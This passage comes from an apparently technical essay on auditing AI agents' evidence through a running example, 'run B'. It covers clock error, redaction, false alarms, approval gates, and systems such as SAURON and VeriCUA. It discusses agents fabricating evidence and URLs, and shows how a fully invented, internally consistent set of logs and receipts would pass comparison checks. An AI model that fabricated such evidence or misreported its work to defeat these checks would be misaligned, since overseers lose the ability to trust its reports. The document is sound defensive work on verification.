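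Some contradictions are absences, such as the missing deployment call in the case of the other team's ID. Zhao accepts an absence as a violation only if the log that should contain the entry is complete for the relevant period. Suppose the other team deployed at 10:23. If run B's log is intact until 10:27, the lack of a deployment call is a contradiction, even if the closing record is missing. If the log breaks off at 10:20, the call may be in the lost part, so the comparison has to return MISSING. Zhao would also report the loss as a record-keeping fault, separately from the verdict.

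### Clock error, redaction and delayed records

The second comparison in run B needs no allowance for clock error, because the runtime recorded both times. The third uses two clocks. If two clocks differ by at most ε and give the times t₁ and t₂ for two events, then

- t₂ − t₁ > ε means that event 1 came first,
- t₂ − t₁ < −ε means that event 2 came first,
- any other difference leaves the order unknown.

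If the agent had reloaded the page at 10:25:33, 3 seconds after the recorded success, the order of the two events would be unknown and the verdict would be inconclusive. Reloading the page again a little later solves this.

Other events can't be repeated so easily. In Zhao's hypothetical example of an agent that sends emails, an authorization server records a person's approval at 10:02:11 and a mail gateway records the delivery at 10:02:15. If the two systems' clocks could differ by 5 seconds, the times alone would not show that the approval came first. Zhao suggests that the gateway check the approval before it delivers an email, which would also establish the order without clocks. In run B, the runtime could similarly put the digest of the test receipt into the deployment request. A deployment record that contains this digest must be newer than the receipt.

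Redaction can cause a false alarm because removing a password from a log changes the log's digest. *NovaFabric* lets an operator redact secrets under a signed attestation before sharing the evidence with an auditor. For run B, the runtime could sign a record of the original log's digest, the redacted log's digest and the position of each removed passage. The auditor could then confirm that the redacted log belongs to the original but would have to trust the runtime about what it removed. If the claim depends on removed information, such as the number of failed tests, the verdict is inconclusive.

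A check may return MISSING only because a record is late, for example when a deployment is still in progress or a sub-agent's receipts have not reached the store. The verifier should wait until a deadline set in advance, then repeat the checks that returned MISSING and any comparisons that depend on them. The deadline should be fixed because an operator who could extend it indefinitely would never have to produce the record.

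### Rejecting honest evidence

Every check can reject valid evidence, and the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of checks. If each of eight independent checks wrongly rejects 0.5% of runs with valid evidence, about 3.9% of those runs (1 − 0.995⁸) fail at least one check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs have faulty evidence and the procedure catches them all. It also rejects about 390 of the 9,900 runs with valid evidence, so about four out of five alarms are false, and reviewers are likely to start approving everything.

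Many false rejections come from the format of the evidence. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) describes a test of models that review projects for approval. One model scored only 0.5 for evidence because it quoted two fields of a record in reverse order, although its decision, findings and actions were all correct. Comparing parsed fields instead of text would avoid this problem. In another group of 127 reviews that failed on evidence, all 205 citations led to sources that the model had read, which rules out invented sources but not inaccurate quotations.

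According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), which examines automatic checks on agents' work, the people who write these checks document where they are too permissive but don't notice where they are too strict. Another common fault was confusing a contradiction with a gap. In 84 of 233 mutants (versions with a deliberate defect), the check found the problem but reported that it couldn't diagnose it, and the agent then stopped instead of trying again.

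A verifier needs tests with both valid and damaged evidence. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that use computers, tests its evaluator on both valid and deliberately corrupted archives. Some of the corrupted archives come from outside the project, which helps because developers rarely think of every fault.

### Judging support separately

After the checks pass, a person or system still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAURON that divides this work. One model proposes statements about what an agent did and cites the evidence for each. A separate component fetches the cited source, compares exact values by program, and sends questions of interpretation to a model that sees only the statement and the cited passage. For run B, the program would compare 214 with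 the receipt, and the model would judge a statement such as "the change fixes the payment bug".

On 637 pairs of a faulty and a clean agent run, SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Sanayei and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, so real ones may be harder to find. SAURON also has no inconclusive verdict. If it runs out of budget before deciding whether a requirement was met, it counts the requirement as unmet. That is reasonable when the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because unproven success shouldn't be rewarded. In an audit, it would mean accusing agents of failures because records were lost.

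*VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for desktop and phone tasks that can abstain. It is a different system from the one of the same name by Wang and colleagues. It separates "attested" evidence, such as a file the verifier has read, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's own completion message. Asserted evidence can never establish success alone. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA decided 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those, while a judge that decided every case was right in 78.4%. The comparison favours VeriCUA because it could leave out difficult cases, but it was still right in 90.5% of all cases when the researchers counted every abstention as a verdict of failure.

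### When to block, wait or ask a person

A gate is a control that allows or stops the next step, such as a release to customers. Kainan and Hershman recommend placing it where the undesirable consequence is still avoidable. Run B has already deployed to staging, so its gate belongs before production.

| Result | Action of the gate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Block, and keep the artefacts for an investigation | Run A's test report |
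| Inconclusive because a record is late | Wait until the deadline | The deployment is still in progress |
| Inconclusive, but the agent can produce better evidence | Ask the agent for it | Old screenshot |
| Inconclusive because a record is lost | Ask a person or repeat the work | Missing closing record |
| Pass, but support is unclear | Ask a person | "The change fixes the payment bug" |
| Pass, and the evidence supports the claim | Allow | The clean case |

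How strict the gate should be depends on what an error would cost. NABAOS can block a response, add a warning or let it pass. Basu suggests blocking for a trading program and warnings for a general assistant. But a good score on other criteria should not outweigh an invalid signature. Liu's rule is

accept ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ (q ≥ θ),

where each g is a mandatory check, q is a quality score and θ is its minimum. The rule is a response to a case in which a package with no completed files had received 100 points. Liu has not yet compared the full design with existing checks.

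The gate must also halt the work when the gate itself breaks. Jarmak describes a gate that stopped enforcing its rule when a program it needed was missing, so scripts could bypass a step that should have waited for a person.

A verdict can also be transplanted from one run to another. *RegenHarness* (2026), a runtime for robots, separates the verifier's verdict from the decision to act on it, and rejects a valid verdict that belongs to an earlier attempt or an outdated state. For run B, the signed verdict should contain the run's identifier, c2, the digests of the evidence and the version of the rules. If the code later changes to c3, the gate can't apply the c2 verdict to it.

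Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Jarmak found no strong evidence that it works, and cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use such systems. Green concluded that people were generally unable to perform the functions those policies gave them. A reviewer is more likely to answer a narrow question correctly, such as whether a changed test is legitimate, and needs to see the failed check and the original records. The answer must also control the next step, such as whether a release goes ahead.

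### NABAOS's checks without receipts

The procedure depends on the runtime's records, but a company may use an outside agent whose internal calls its runtime can't observe. For agents that carry out tasks on the web, Basu proposes five checks on the result instead:

| Check | What NABAOS does | A comparable check for run B |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Tests the format and data types | Is the number of passed tests a whole number? |
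| URL re-fetching | Opens every cited web address and compares the content | Does the staging page exist and show the new form? |
| Computation replay | Repeats deterministic calculations | Do the tests pass on c2? |
| Temporal consistency | Looks for impossible or contradictory dates | Did the tests end before the deployment started? |
| Cross-source verification | Compares important facts with an independent source | Does the deployment service list c2? |

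These checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds, mostly because of network requests. Basu reports that re-fetching caught 78.4% of fabricated URLs. He attributes the misses to sites that limit automated requests or block some countries, and to pages that change.

Another reason re-fetching can't catch everything is that the benchmark counts a URL as fabricated if the agent never opened it, even if the page is real. If the agent cites such a page and guesses its content correctly, re-fetching finds nothing wrong. All five checks test whether a result is plausible or true, not whether it came from a particular run.

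### Artefacts invented together

Suppose run B's agent did no work and fabricated all the evidence: a log, a test report for c2, a deployment record for c2 and a screenshot. It chose times in the right order and copied each digest into the matching event. All the comparisons in step 7 would still hold, because they only compare fields with one another, and anyone who fills in every field can make them agree with a short script.

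Signatures stop the agent from forging records, but not an operator who holds the key. *ZeroGate* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, treats a matching file list as showing only that a package is consistent, and a signature as showing only which key issued it. It therefore also downloads stored files again by a separate route and keeps the result. In run B, the lookup at the deployment service has the same purpose. If an independent company runs the service, the operator can't invent dep-318 without that company's help, but can still deploy c2 for real and invent only the tests.

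The number of artefacts that agree is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Run B's log, test report and terminal screenshot may all contain "214 passed", but all three come from the output of call 12, so they amount to one observation. For this reason, Liu's design merges repeated copies of the same evidence and counts only independently produced sources as corroboration.

*Loop Engineering* calls for evidence from a system other than the one that started the action, where practical. The other system can belong to the same organisation, so this helps more against a mistaken agent than against a dishonest operator. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes the risk as greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence, for example when an agent writes both a patch and its tests. For run B's tests, the customer can get an independent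 observation by running a protected test suite on c2. If three tests fail every time, the agreement among the operator's records becomes weak evidence.
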